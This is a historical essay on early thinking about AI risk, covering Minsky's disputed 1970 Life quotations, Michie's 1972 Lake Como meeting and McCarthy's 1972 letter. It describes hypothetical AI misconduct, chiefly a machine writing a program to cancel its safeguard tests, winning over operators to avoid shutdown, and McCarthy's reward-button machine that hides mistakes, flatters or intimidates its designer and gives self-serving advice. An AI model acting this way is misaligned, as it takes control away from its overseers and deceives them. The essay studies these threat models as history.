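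Darrach reported that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" that within three to eight years there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. At that point it would begin to educate itself at fantastic speed. In a few months it would be at "genius level", and a few months later its powers would be "incalculable". Darrach wrote that he checked this with other researchers, many of whom thought the timetable somewhat wishful. A common reply was "give us 15 years", but he claimed that they all agreed such a machine would come.

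Most of the article's argument about danger comes from Minsky and his colleagues at Project MAC, a computing project at MIT. Darrach reported their reasoning that a computer that can program a computer will lead fairly soon to one that can design and build a computer far more intelligent than itself, and so on indefinitely. "I'm afraid the spiral could get out of control," Minsky says in the article. This reasoning closely follows Good's second and third claims, including the idea of machines designing other machines.

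Darrach also gave a reason why careful instructions might not keep such a machine docile. Programmers could have a supercomputer test important decisions for their value to human beings, but an autonomous machine could presumably write another program that cancelled the test. It would need only enough inventiveness to get round a restriction, not malice. Samuel's argument that a machine's aims always come from its programmer does not rule this out, because the machine would be using an ability that the programmer had given it.

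Darrach asked about unplugging the machine. According to the article, Minsky replied that switching off a system that defends a country or runs its economy is like cutting off the country's food supply, and that the Russians were only about three years behind. Good also distrusted the off switch in 1970, because the machine might win over its operators. In Minsky's version, people would depend on the machine too much to turn it off, even if it did nothing to stop them. Darrach reported that Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert concluded that somebody had to solve the problem of control before computers took charge of systems essential to society.

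In a widely quoted passage, Minsky then says that once computers got control, people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the machines allowed it. "If we're lucky," he says, "they might decide to keep us as pets." He also says he had warned "again and again" people in the Pentagon, which was paying for most of the research. If this is true, Minsky had done more about the danger by 1970 than his signed work suggests.

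### The case against the quotations

Minsky denied the quotations. The historian Daniel Crevier, whom Muehlhauser quotes, wrote that Minsky vehemently denied the forecast of three to eight years when he saw it in print, and issued a letter denouncing the article. Another historian, Pamela McCorduck, described a long rebuttal. In an interview printed in 1997, Minsky said that the quotation was "made up". The timing of the letter supports his denial, because nobody could yet know in 1970 that the forecast would fail, so he was not trying to escape an embarrassing record. But he had another reason to disown the article, which accused his main funder of carelessness.

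Bert Raphael, one of the leaders of the robot project, made a more specific complaint, and he had no need to defend Minsky's forecasts. According to McCorduck, Raphael had spent a lot of time with Darrach. Raphael told her that the team never demonstrated anything for the journalist because it was switching computer systems the whole time he was there. He said that Darrach had written about things he never saw, and that many of the direct quotations were "imaginary or completely out of context".

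Other evidence fits Raphael's account. *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017) gathers the recollections of people who had built or known the robot. The team moved to a more powerful computer in 1970 and began to rewrite much of the software at about that time. The robot operated in half a dozen rooms of large painted blocks. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, remembered it as slow and laborious, and thought it probably never travelled as much as a kilometre in total. At the speed Darrach gave, it would have covered that distance in under ten minutes.

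But Darrach did not invent the ramp test. Photographs from 7 October 1969, which the website Cyberneticzoo includes in *1967*, show the robot pushing a ramp to a platform after an almost identical order. He was also right that the robot used the baseboards, which its builders had darkened so that it could correct its estimate of its position. He seems to have learned about a real experiment from the team and then written it up as something he had watched, adding a corridor and making the robot much faster.

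The article also misspells the robot Shakey's name as "Shaky" and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Darrach claimed that, with the right equipment and basic instructions, the robot could travel about the moon for months, collecting rocks and bridging crevices, without any signal from the earth. Crevier wrote that it could barely manage straight corridors. These errors do not bear directly on what Minsky said, but they suggest that nobody checked the article very carefully.

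The forecast of three to eight years also fits badly with everything else that Minsky said about dates.

| Statement | What Minsky forecast | Dates it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Remark of 1961 | Machines may surpass people in general intelligence | Within his lifetime (he died in 2016) |
| Textbook of 1967 | AI "substantially solved" | By the 1990s |
| *Life*, 1970 (disputed) | A machine with average human intelligence | 1973 to 1978 |
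| Interview of 1997, recalling his earlier view | An intelligent system, if researchers worked really hard | "Four to four hundred years" |

Minsky wrote "within a generation" in 1967, so he would have had to become much more optimistic in three years to say what *Life* printed. His own later account, a range of four to four hundred years, is also unreliable because it does not match "within a generation". Minsky credited the range to McCarthy, but Muehlhauser could trace Minsky's use of it back only to 1981, and the earliest version he found from McCarthy himself, "five to 500 years", dates from 1977. Minsky may have remembered a caution that he learned after 1970. The 1967 textbook is therefore the best guide to what he expected in 1970.

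It is unclear whether Minsky disowned the remarks about pets, the spiral or the Pentagon. Crevier's account and the 1997 interview concern only the forecast. McCorduck wrote that Minsky denied "quotations", in the plural, but Muehlhauser could not find the rebuttal and asked in 2016 whether anyone still had a copy. Minsky may well have said something like the spiral remark, which is close to what he had published four years earlier. The discussion of control in the *Life* article goes much further than his half sentence on the subject in 1966. The case that he took Good's fourth claim seriously in these years is weak because it relies on that article. His signed texts support only the view that he restated the runaway in his own words and left control as an open question.

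### How the public met the idea

Magazine readers had met the fear of intelligent machines before 1970. In 1964 Burck wrote in *Fortune* that some people feared computers would become so intelligent, and even creative, that most people would sink to a "humiliating and intolerably inferior role". He also listed a separate fear, that people would hand over important decisions, including moral ones, because machines made them so neatly. Neither fear involves an intelligence explosion, because in both cases researchers improve the machines and people have time to watch it happen.

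Minsky's 1966 article, which added the idea of a rapid evolutionary process, reached some readers outside computing. *Human Enhancement Beyond the Machine Age*, an essay for designers, quoted his sentence about that process and took the point "seriously". It argued that designers should feel some urgency because parts of artificial intelligence had already arrived, though it did not expect the rest to come simply or all at once. The essay drew a lesson about how to design toys, furniture and cities, and did not treat Minsky's sentence as a warning about losing control.

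Minsky was also scientific consultant on the best-known fictional treatment of the subject, Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which a spaceship's computer, HAL, turns on its crew. David Stork, whose book about HAL contains the 1997 interview, recalls that Kubrick asked Minsky countless questions about what computers might be able to do 33 years later. HAL never designs a better machine, so audiences saw people lose control of a computer without an intelligence explosion.

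Shakey gave reporters a real machine to write about. SRI's *Shakey the Robot* mentions an article in *The New York Times* in April 1968 and a picture in *National Geographic* in November 1970, the same month as Darrach's article in *Life*. Darrach combined the robot with runaway self-improvement, a short deadline and the loss of control, and presented all of it as the scientists' opinion. He ended with Ross Quillian, a researcher on computer memory, who was asked about a conflict between people and machines and said that his loyalties "go to intelligent life, no matter in what medium it may arise". Darrach also wrote that many computer scientists dismissed talk of computer autonomy as "cybernetic hoopla", though he described most of them as engineers preoccupied with hardware. Minsky and Raphael objected only after the article was published, so readers of that issue did not see that they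 disputed it.

The line about pets continued to circulate after the denials. In 2001 American Heritage combined it with the 1967 forecast and quoted Minsky as saying that "within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets". In *Life* the line had no date, and being kept as pets was the lucky outcome.

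## Michie's 1972 meeting on the dangers of machine intelligence

In 1970, Good proposed that somebody start an association to deal with the dangers of the ultraintelligent machine. That August, Michie began talking to the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, about a conference on the social responsibility of people who worked on machine intelligence. The foundation hosted it from 11 to 15 June 1972 at the Villa Serbelloni, its centre on Lake Como in Italy. Ten men discussed dangers and remedies, then signed a conclusion that did not call for any action. Powell reconstructed the meeting from archives in London and New York.

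### Good's call for an association

In a passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes, Good argued that the effects of an ultraintelligent machine, good or bad, would be so large that people should already be considering them, even if the machine was unlikely to come soon. He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980, four years before the earliest date in the forecast he made in the same paper.

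Good was less sure how bad the worst outcome would be. If machines replaced people and were not conscious, he wrote, their complex society would continue with nobody there to take an interest in it. He gave this "zombie world" a value of zero, and gave a negative value to societies in which most people had lived in misery and a few in luxury. This view might make safeguards seem less urgent, but Good still wanted them discussed.

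Good's proposal was easy to overlook. It appeared in the first volume of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*, in a paper that also sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come, and mentioned a scheme for "press-button peace" based on computerised cooperation between countries.

The documents Powell describes don't directly link Good's proposal to Michie's conference, but the two men had plenty of chances to discuss it. They had been close friends at Bletchley Park, and Alonso, of City St George's, University of London, says both sat on the first steering committee of the study group that became Britain's learned society for AI. Michie also used one of Good's words in April 1971, when he told the foundation he wanted to address "some very startling social repercussions".

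But "repercussions" is a common word, and the threats Michie listed were unemployment, damage to people's intellectual self-image, and military dangers, none of which requires an ultraintelligent machine. Michie put Good's 1965 chapter on the reading list, but Powell does not mention the 1970 paper among Michie's selections, or Good among the people Michie invited. If Michie had been answering Good's call, he would probably have invited him. Michie's interest in the danger may well have come partly from Good, but the plan for the conference seems to have grown out of Michie's conversations with Richard Gregory, a colleague at Edinburgh.

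### From responsibility to implications

Gregory was an experimental psychologist who had founded the Edinburgh department with Michie and the chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins. By 1970 he had left for a chair at Bristol, and he did not attend the meeting. Michie had written nothing substantial on the subject, so he sent the foundation Gregory's paper *Social implications of intelligent machines* (1971) to show what the conference would be like. Jacob Bronowski, a mathematician and writer whom the foundation consulted, replied that a conference "on the same theme and standard" certainly deserved support.

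Gregory thought that the important effects of a technology often have origins that nobody notices. His example was the horse-drawn bus, which led builders to put up poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, where residents fell ill. A survey of expert opinion about buses would probably have missed this. He also argued that measuring outcomes could not settle whether to have a machine judge, because the question was a moral one. He wrote that perhaps the most important questions concerned "the ethics of responsibility".

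Michie first titled the conference *The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker*, but later changed it to *The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research*. Powell considers the change significant because it moved the subject from morality to consequences, which suited prediction and left room for benefits. A conference on implications could discuss what was likely to happen without considering what researchers ought to do.

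The new title is more likely to have come from Gregory's paper than from Good's 1962 essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Good's title resembles it slightly more, but Michie had just used Gregory's paper to win support.

### The ten participants and their reading

Five of the ten worked at universities: Michie, McCarthy and Cordell Green of Stanford, Peter Landin of Queen Mary College in London, and John Alan Robinson of Syracuse University. (Powell places McCarthy at MIT, but he had left about ten years earlier.) Robert Taylor and Daniel Bobrow came from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, Peter Will from IBM, and Takayasu Ito from Mitsubishi Electric. Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, was the only participant from outside the field. Michie invited him as a "lay assessor" because Balfour took a personal interest in machine intelligence.

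Michie thought this group was varied, but the variety was in who employed its members. Taylor had spent five years at the Pentagon's research agency, and Ito had worked with the Japanese trade ministry. William Olson, who ran the villa, wrote afterwards that besides "computerologists" the group had badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

One person there with a different training was Michie's wife, Jean Hayes Michie, a psychologist at Strathclyde University. Michie insisted in his letters that she was a "bona fide member" of the conference. Olson accepted this, but the organisers did not make her a panellist or speaker, and Olson counted her with the other wives as "non-conferees". Green left her out of his outline of the discussions, so her contribution is unknown.

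Michie's reading list was also narrow. Besides Good's chapter, it included a paper by McCarthy and Patrick Hayes on philosophical problems in AI and one by Green on programs that answer questions. Neither paper deals with social effects. The most critical item was *On the impact of the computer on society* (1972) by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT. Weizenbaum objected to essays that told the public to rely on computer scientists for protection from computers. He wanted people to look at side effects, including the effect on "man's image of himself".

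Powell criticises Michie for leaving out work that was easy to find, such as Lewis Mumford's history of technology and power and Wiener's 1960 article in *Science*. Wiener's article is the more serious omission, because the group spent part of its time on the problem he had described, which is that people may not follow what a machine is doing quickly enough to correct it.

### The dangers in Green's outline

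Green wrote an outline of the topics, which survives among Michie's papers. The dangers in it were that:

- people would lose freedom by handing decisions over to machines;
- people would lose control because they could not understand complex systems;
- autonomous networks running cities would disregard human values;
- computers would provide "aids for political megalomaniacs";
- democracies would become tyrannical, with better techniques for detecting, persuading and coercing people;
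- countries would enter a "cut-throat competition" in machine intelligence.

None of these dangers involves a machine that designs a better machine. The group had Good's chapter, but it discussed losing control and not an intelligence explosion. Michie raised the possibility of takeover separately, in a questionnaire he gave participants on the first and last days. The item on Green's list that came closest to Good's argument was a benefit, a "major (overwhelming)" contribution to scientific understanding of the universe. He listed people merging with computers into "mixed societies" separately, as something that might be either good or bad.

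In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), a *Nature* article based on lectures he gave in London the previous November, Michie described how the group thought people might gradually lose control of computer systems. Ordinary computing would in any case lead cities to connect the computers that handled telephones, electricity, sewage, traffic, police, banking, schools and hospitals. Later the networks would probably become able to plan and make decisions, as a by-product of research on robots for exploring space and the oceans. City dwellers might then depend on systems that nobody could fully understand or control.

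In this account, the danger could come from a network too complicated to understand and too useful to turn off, even if no machine surpassed human intelligence. *Life* had attributed a similar thought to Minsky in 1970. This forecast is more cautious than Good's and easier to defend, because every step extends something engineers were already doing. But a slow process also gives people time to notice and correct mistakes, which the intelligence explosion would not. Researchers who worried about the slow danger therefore had less reason to think that safeguards must be ready in advance.

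### The proposed remedies

Most of the remedies were technical. Michie recommended auditing procedures for computer programs, research on "program-understanding programs" and "system-understanding systems", and programs to teach people how to use intelligent systems. An auditor would check what a program did, while a program-understanding program would analyse another program, presumably to explain to people how it worked. Such a program would at least address Wiener's worry about speed, since a computer could do the analysis much faster than a person.

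The remedy also requires people who cannot understand the network running their city to trust the program that explains it, and a program good enough to explain such a network may be no easier to understand. The remedy works best if explaining a system takes a much simpler program than running it, but neither Michie's article nor Powell's extracts from the outline discuss whether this is so.

Green suggested that the state might guard against megalomaniacs by monitoring and controlling access to large databases, and that somebody should identify the "critical links in society" where monitoring was possible. Powell credits Bobrow with the idea of government control over large data sets. This was one of the few proposals that involved government, and it conflicts with another of Green's fears, that means of detection might make a democracy tyrannical. A government that monitored databases to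 keep tyrants out would acquire some of those means, and they would help a megalomaniac who was already in office.

Green also recorded suggestions that machine intelligence could be used to deal with its own dangers, through "computer-driven filtering" and the "validation of new policy proposals". On this view, slowing the research made little sense because the research would supply the remedy. Powell notes that the group readily listed risks but would not consider limits on its own work.

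### The signed conclusion

At the end, the group signed a joint conclusion and shared it with the Rockefeller Foundation. They agreed that computer science and automation already had a wide range of increasingly important social consequences. But they said more time was needed for machine intelligence to be "developed to any significant degree", and they did not commit to further work on the subject.

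Powell shows from the Rockefeller Foundation's papers that McCarthy attended the meeting as an expert speaker. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden had written in *AI: Its Nature and Future* (2016) that when some researchers met on Lake Como, McCarthy "refused to join them" because he thought it too soon for speculation. Her mistake is understandable, since he had doubted beforehand that the meeting would be useful.

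Powell quotes McCarthy as evidence, saying that it was "too early to speculate", but her footnote cites the same page of Boden's book where Boden says he refused to come. The wording is therefore less reliable than the letters and reports from the archive. The opinion itself is better attested. Balfour wrote to Michie in June 1972 that he was unsure whether "the time is yet right", Olson noticed similar doubts in the group, and the signed conclusion is similar in spirit.

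### Michie's attempts at a second meeting

Balfour told Michie that there "seemed rather little support" among the participants for continuing. Michie nevertheless asked in 1973 for four thousand pounds for a two-year study, in which he would consult the same group and additional expert witnesses on education, society and politics. He admitted that the meeting had treated these matters only "superficially". In *Nature* he described the outline and the collection of documents as an early stage of a study that would take several years.

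Michie then tried to bring the group together at Spetsai in Greece. He planned the meeting for 1974, then 1975, then 1976, but each time he could not find enough money or participants. By now he was corresponding on the subject mainly with Balfour, the one member who did not work in the field, and was frustrated that the others had lost interest. He wrote that the discussion needed "broadening influences" and invited Michael Hurst, an Oxford historian and political scientist, whom he also had in mind to write a book on the subject. He separated the Spetsai plan from his regular Machine Intelligence workshops to make room for people like Hurst.

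He also invited the Labour politician Shirley Williams, who became a cabinet minister in 1974. Michie had left the Communist Party in the 1950s but remained a socialist, and had written about science for the *Daily Worker*. His politics probably made it natural to turn to ministers as well as researchers. In 1977 he raised the subject again at a workshop in Leningrad, and wrote to Balfour about the importance of East and West working together on "neutral soil". This was at least a partial response to one of the fears on Green's list, competition between countries.

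Sometime between 1973 and 1984, Michie proposed an undergraduate course at Edinburgh on the philosophy, practice and social implications of machine intelligence. He recommended only one text as preliminary reading, a 1973 survey in which researchers forecast the field's applications. After Olson's criticism and the plans for Spetsai, he still approached the subject largely through experts' predictions.

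Powell documents more effort by Michie over these years than by anyone else in the group, but Michie's efforts did not produce the standing body that Good had wanted. The last Spetsai plan failed in 1976, four years before Good's deadline.

### How much of Good's argument Michie accepted

Michie clearly believed that machines could go beyond what their makers put into them. He wrote in *Nature* that Samuel's checkers program had learned to play as well as a good county player, far better than Samuel could, and that this had helped to discredit cruder versions of the doctrine that "you only get out what you put in". Samuel had defended a version of that doctrine against Wiener.

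Michie was more careful about how close the field had come to general intelligence. He listed seven abilities that a complete system would need. It would have to:

- form a picture of its surroundings;
- make plans;
- look for the information it needed while carrying them out;
- recover from mistakes;
- cope with messy situations;
- accept new goals;
- learn from its record of failures and successes.

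He applied the list to the computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft to the moon and back. He gave it a significant mark only for gathering information as it went, because its programmers had worked out beforehand what it should do in every likely situation. A trip to the tobacconist and back would be much harder for a machine, since the stairs might be blocked or the front door locked. He said that each ability already existed in some experimental system and complete but very primitive working models seemed "not very far off". He left the question of how long it would take to raise them to near-human performance for separate consideration.

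Learning from experience is the ability on the list closest to Good's idea of runaway improvement. But Michie meant that a system would revise its picture of its surroundings, not that it would design a better version of itself. He mentioned a link between his field and automatic program-writing, but did not ask what would happen if such programs rewrote themselves.

Michie did not cite Good in the article, although it has 42 references, includes his account of the meeting and appeared only eight months after he had put Good's chapter on the reading list. This does not show that he rejected the argument. He had asked the participants about takeover and reported the results of a wider poll on the question. In the published record, he took seriously the possibility that complicated systems might cause a loss of control, but he did not discuss the intelligence explosion.

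Michie remained an optimist. When Weizenbaum attacked the field in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Michie answered that reason, knowledge and technology were "on balance, forces for good", and accused him of demagogy. Michie wanted society to prepare for machine intelligence, but did not think researchers should stop developing it.

### Money or conviction

Powell thinks the claim that 1972 was too early to speculate was "disingenuous", since the group had just spent five days speculating. She attributes the delay to researchers' fear for their funding and their trust that more advanced machines would supply the answers. She applies the first reason mainly to Michie and the second mainly to McCarthy, and says historians need to do more work on how the two combined in each participant.

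The applied mathematician James Lighthill was reviewing British AI research for the Science Research Council, and his report singled out Michie's work for criticism. Powell argues that Michie knew this criticism was coming when he settled the final agenda, and therefore added the benefits of machine intelligence to a meeting he had first planned entirely around its threats.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
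| August 1970 | Michie first discusses the conference with the Rockefeller Foundation |
| April 1971 | He still uses the word "responsibility" and lists only threats |
| 21 February 1972 | He writes that Lighthill should either "be for us" or "get with it" |
| Late March 1972 | A letter listed in the British Library's catalogue of his papers concerns a conference on "social implications" |
| 11–15 June 1972 | The group meets |
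| July 1972 | Date on the report that Lighthill published in *Artificial Intelligence* (1973) |

The February letter shows that Michie knew about the review and expected trouble, but not that he knew what Lighthill would conclude. The report is dated one month after the meeting. Michie could have changed the title for fear of Lighthill at any time from the start of the review. He could also have changed it in the summer of 1971 to match Gregory's paper, which had just impressed the foundation's advisers. Powell's explanation for the benefits is plausible, but the dates fit the other explanation just as well.

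Fear for his funding is a poor explanation of why Michie signed the conclusion. Critics of AI in 1972 were more likely to complain that the field had achieved too little than that it was too dangerous. If Michie had needed to convince them, he would hardly have wanted to sign a statement that machine intelligence had yet to be developed "to any significant degree". If he had said "later" because he feared that talk of danger would frighten sponsors, he would probably have dropped the subject once the report was out. Instead he applied for money to study it further, and spent the next three years trying to arrange another meeting.

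Most of the other participants did not depend on British research grants. Four worked for large companies and three at American universities. Powell points out that government money for basic research was also becoming scarcer in the United States, which could have worried the Americans, but this general trend is not evidence of what they were thinking at the villa. Balfour fits her view least well, because he was a banker with no laboratory to protect and he also doubted that the time was right.

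Listing dangers for five days and then deciding that it is too early to act on them is also consistent. The participants may have been able to name the risks but not known which of the proposed safeguards would work on machines that nobody knew how to build. That would be a sincere reason for waiting, though a weak one if safeguards take longer to develop than the machines.

Powell's other explanation, trust that technical answers would come later, has better support. This trust appears in Green's outline and in the speech that McCarthy prepared in April 1972, where he wrote that "with AI we will understand the consequences of alternate policies much better". The argument does not depend on funding, and McCarthy kept returning to it.

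The idea that a machine could advise people on how to use machines is close to Good's hope in 1965 that the ultraintelligent machine would tell people how to control it. Both have the same gap, because the advice is only worth having if the machine is already trustworthy, and somebody has to make it trustworthy without its help. McCarthy gave a reason to think this would be easy, based on what a computer would want.

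## McCarthy's reply of 1972 and 1973

On 21 April 1972, seven weeks before the meeting on Lake Como, McCarthy wrote to Michie from Stanford University to explain why he expected machines to be docile. His letter set out in eleven numbered points the position he would take at the meeting, and Powell cites the same text as McCarthy's planned speech. McCarthy thought that programs could probably surpass people and would far exceed them soon after matching them. He also described how a machine might come to control its designer. Even so, he thought that policy could wait, and in a 1973 memorandum he added that little could or should be done about the danger yet.

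McCarthy did not mention Good in the letter, and it is unclear whether he had read Good's chapter by April. But he gave reasons for his views on most of Good's claims, which Simon, Minsky and Michie had not done in their signed work.

### Five to 500 years

McCarthy's first point was close to Good's first claim. He thought it "probably possible to make computer programs more intelligent than humans in every way". Second, he declined to say when this would happen. He thought researchers still had to make some fundamental discoveries, which might take a stroke of genius like Newton's or Einstein's, and had most likely not even identified the fundamental problems. The wait might be anywhere from five to five hundred years.

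The range later appeared in the newspapers. In the 1977 article where Muehlhauser first found it, McCarthy also said that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. His 1972 letter to Michie had already given the range and mentioned Einstein. Minsky later said that in 1970 he had shared McCarthy's "realism" about dates. The letter shows that McCarthy was talking this way by 1972, but not that Minsky agreed with him.

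McCarthy kept the range for thirty years. He repeated it in *The far out future of AI* (1987), a short article about life after machines reach human level. He gave it again in *The Singularity* (2002), in which he and the journalist Forrest Sawyer each replied to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted a date for human-level machines.

| Year | What McCarthy was forecasting | Earliest date | Latest date |
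|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Programs more intelligent than people in every way | 1977 | 2472 |
| 1977 | Success in AI, as a reporter quoted him | 1982 | 2477 |
| 1978 | Domestic robots, as a reporter paraphrased him | 1983 | 2478 |
| 1987 | Human-level AI | 1992 | 2487 |
| 2002 | Human-level AI | 2007 | 2502, "although I doubt it will take that long" |

Both dates moved forward with the calendar because McCarthy was describing a missing idea that somebody might have at any time. Nobody could prove such a range wrong within a working lifetime, and it gives little sense of what he thought likely. Muehlhauser points out that much depends on how McCarthy spread his expectations across the range. If success were equally likely in every year, the chance of it within fifty years would be about 9 per cent. If it were equally likely in each doubling of the wait, the chance would be 50 per cent.

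McCarthy had probably been more hopeful earlier. In a 1961 discussion with Pierce, he called Pierce's general picture "almost completely false" because it was static and based on the computers of the day. Half a century after the Dartmouth workshop, he said the workshop had fallen short of his expectations mainly because "AI is harder than we thought". Muehlhauser guesses that McCarthy's initial expectations were similar to Simon's and Minsky's.

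The lower figure matters most for the rest of the letter. If programs better than people might exist by 1977, any safeguard that needed more than five years of work could come too late even if work on it began in 1972.

### Faster computers

In his third point, McCarthy rejected the idea, common in science fiction, that robots and people would live as equal partners. He argued that a machine as intelligent as a person would become much more intelligent with "just the next generation computer", so equality would not last.

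He gave no figures, but an invented example shows how this would work. Suppose a program does the work of one able person at the same speed as that person. If its owner moves it to a computer ten times faster, it can do a year of that person's work in 36.5 days, without any change to its instructions.

Good's intelligence explosion depends on machines that design their successors, but in McCarthy's version the program does not need to know anything about computer design. Engineers at computer companies build faster computers, as they would have anyway, and somebody buys one. Unlike Good's argument, McCarthy's therefore does not require each round of design to set off the next.

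McCarthy's argument supports Good's first claim, that machines can surpass people, better than it supports runaway improvement. A faster computer improves the program's performance once, and the next improvement has to wait until engineers build another computer. People would also still have a say, since they could decline to buy the new machine. The argument resembles Good's remark about getting an ultraintelligent machine for twice the money.

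The two mechanisms could work together. If engineers take five years to design a new computer, an equally capable program that runs ten times faster might do it in six months, provided the work consists only of thinking. Factories, materials and testing would slow this down. McCarthy did not combine the two mechanisms in the letter.

McCarthy (1972), in *Robots*, an introductory article in a file dated 6 February, gave an example that suggests some caution about assuming that ten times the speed would make a program much more intelligent. A chess program looks ahead by considering its own moves, the opponent's replies, and so on. Once it has found one reply that refutes a move, it can stop examining the other replies to that move. With this rule, called alpha-beta, and well-ordered moves, a program might look at 10,000 positions to get a result that would otherwise take 100,000,000. McCarthy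 wrote that the difference would let a slow computer beat a fast one.

Matching that gain by speed alone would require a computer 10,000 times faster. A tenfold increase does much less in chess, because the number of positions multiplies with every move the program looks ahead. Researchers call this the combinatorial explosion, which is unrelated to Good's intelligence explosion. If each position offers thirty moves, looking one move further ahead multiplies the work by thirty, or by five or six with alpha-beta at its best. A computer ten times faster would therefore search about one move further, counting each side's moves separately. The gain would be larger in work that branches more slowly, such as reading everything written on a subject or checking a long calculation.

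It also matters whether "equal" means equal in speed as well as in quality. The first program to give answers as good as a person's might take a hundred times as long to produce them. On a computer ten times faster, it would still be ten times slower than a person, so the partnership that McCarthy thought unlikely might last for several generations of computers.

On the other hand, McCarthy believed that the field was short of ideas. If computers keep getting faster while researchers wait for the right idea, the first program to use it may run on a computer far more powerful than it needs. The program would then pass human ability almost at once, and a longer wait would make the jump larger. McCarthy did not draw this conclusion in the letter, but it follows from his second and third points.

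By 1987 he expected AI to stay at human level for only "a very short time, e.g. a few weeks", as he wrote in *The far out future of AI*, because people would spend money to run it on faster computers. He thought writers preferred robots of about human level because they could then reuse ordinary plots, with the robots as conquerors or victims.

McCarthy did not think progress as a whole was speeding up. In his reply to Kurzweil he wrote that inventions had changed people's lives faster in the nineteenth century than in the twentieth, citing the railway, the telegraph and anaesthesia. He expected human-level machines to transform society, but not as the last step in a general acceleration.

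### The reward button

McCarthy's fourth point was that robots were unlikely to develop "human-like goals of freedom or power", because programmers would have to make a deliberate effort to simulate the complexity of human motivation. He thought it "easier and better" to program computers to tell people how to achieve goals subject to constraints. This was a more modest argument than Samuel's, since McCarthy allowed that programmers could give a machine such goals but saw no good reason to do so.

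McCarthy had sounded less sure that February. In *Robots* he listed the problems that researchers had to solve. One was how to represent a robot's purposes in a computer, including "restrictions we would like robots to observe". Another was how people could be sure that intelligent robots would "behave nicely" and not get notions of conquering the world, either for themselves or for people who might like to do that. He wrote that researchers had started work on all these problems but had solved none. The two texts don't contradict each other, because a problem can be unsolved and still look manageable, but the constraints McCarthy relied on in April were much the same as the restrictions that nobody could yet represent properly in February.

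In his seventh point, McCarthy wrote that a lot depended on how researchers achieved AI. They might come to understand intelligence and program computers accordingly, which was the approach he advocated and thought most likely to succeed. His eighth point considered the possibility that they might instead build a system that improved itself without people understanding the improvements. He wrote that this approach "may be dangerous if done without precautions and understanding". His example was a machine programmed to induce its designer to press a reward button. It might find it easier to get its reward "by controlling him than by catering to his whims".

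The designer presses the button when he likes what the machine has done. The machine modifies itself, keeping changes that lead to more presses and dropping those that lead to fewer. While it is weak, it can get presses only by doing what he wants. As it becomes more capable, it might find other methods, such as hiding its mistakes, flattering him, or making him afraid to displease it. If one of these brings more presses than good work does, the machine will keep using it, even though nobody has programmed it to want power and it doesn't value power for its own sake.

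Samuel's checkers program could affect the results it learned from only by playing checkers. But McCarthy's machine gets its score from a person, so it can raise the score by changing either its work or the person.

The example weakens much of McCarthy's fourth point. He was probably right that a machine would not acquire human ambition by accident, but people have more reason to fear losing control than the machine's motive for taking it. A machine that controls its designer to get a button pressed is as much a problem as one that enjoys being in charge.

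McCarthy could have answered that his fourth point concerns programs that people write and understand, while his eighth concerns systems that rewrite themselves. This is the most natural reading of the letter, and it makes the two points consistent. It also means that his reassurance holds only if researchers succeed by the approach he preferred.

Even that may be too generous, because a program that people have written carefully can also seek control as a means to something else. Suppose a firm asks a program how to raise profits within the law. The program might work out that profits would rise if the managers gave it more authority, and recommend this every year. It would be following its instructions exactly, because the firm set no limit on the program's authority, just as the owner of Wiener's bottle factory set none on unsold stock. The constraints have to cover methods that nobody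 has thought of.

McCarthy did not say what precautions might prevent the reward problem. The obvious one is to keep the machine away from the button, but this does not help if the machine manipulates the designer. Two years earlier, Good had noticed the same weakness in the off switch.

McCarthy thought that "present efforts along this line" were too primitive to be dangerous. This was sensible in 1972, since a program cannot manipulate a person without some idea of how people behave. He had reason not to worry about such systems yet, but no reason to think they would stay primitive until researchers had solved the problem.

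### Asking the machine for advice

In his fifth point, McCarthy wrote that people could devise adequate safeguards to ensure that they understood the consequences of acting on a computer's advice. He also expected AI to make the consequences of different policies clearer. He concluded that startling results from giving computers control of decisions were unlikely.

In his ninth point, McCarthy applied the same idea to AI itself. He argued that policy could wait, because researchers who understood human-level AI well enough to produce it would know much more about each policy's consequences. If they had an intelligent system, one of the first things to ask it would be what different policies on its use would lead to. He repeated this suggestion in *The far out future of AI*.

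The plan needs a machine that knows the answer and reports it honestly. Being more intelligent than people might give the machine the knowledge, but not the honesty. The clearest example is the machine with the reward button. Its advice would be least reliable on the most important question, whether the designer should keep the button or give the machine more freedom. It would give whatever answer led to more presses, which might be the one he hoped to hear or the one that made him easier to control.

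People can sometimes check an answer without trusting its source. If a machine proposes a mathematical proof, a mathematician can check the steps, and if it proposes a faster way to sort records, a programmer can try it. A policy on machines is harder to check, because its consequences might take decades to appear and a country could not adopt two policies and compare them. People could first test the machine on short-term forecasts, but accurate ones would not show that it was honest about its own future.

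McCarthy's preferred approach would help here, because people who understood how a program reasoned might be able to follow its reasoning. But his third point makes this harder, because if a program does a year's thinking in 36.5 days, a person reading at an ordinary pace might need the whole year to go through it. Wiener had the same worry about fast machines.

The advice would also come too late to help people decide whether to build the machine, how quickly to build it, or which country should have it first. By McCarthy's estimate of 1987, they would then have perhaps a few weeks before it was well beyond human level.

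Powell reads McCarthy as believing that AI offered the best hope of "objective" solutions to society's problems. But in the letter McCarthy asked for something narrower, a report on the consequences of each policy, which leaves people to choose among them. He made this explicit in 1987, when he asked what people mean by "we" in the question "What shall we do with it?" He noted that there were many societies with different preferences, and he hoped that some would let individuals decide how to use AI within limits set by law. Even if machines told everyone the truth about the consequences, people could still disagree about what to do.

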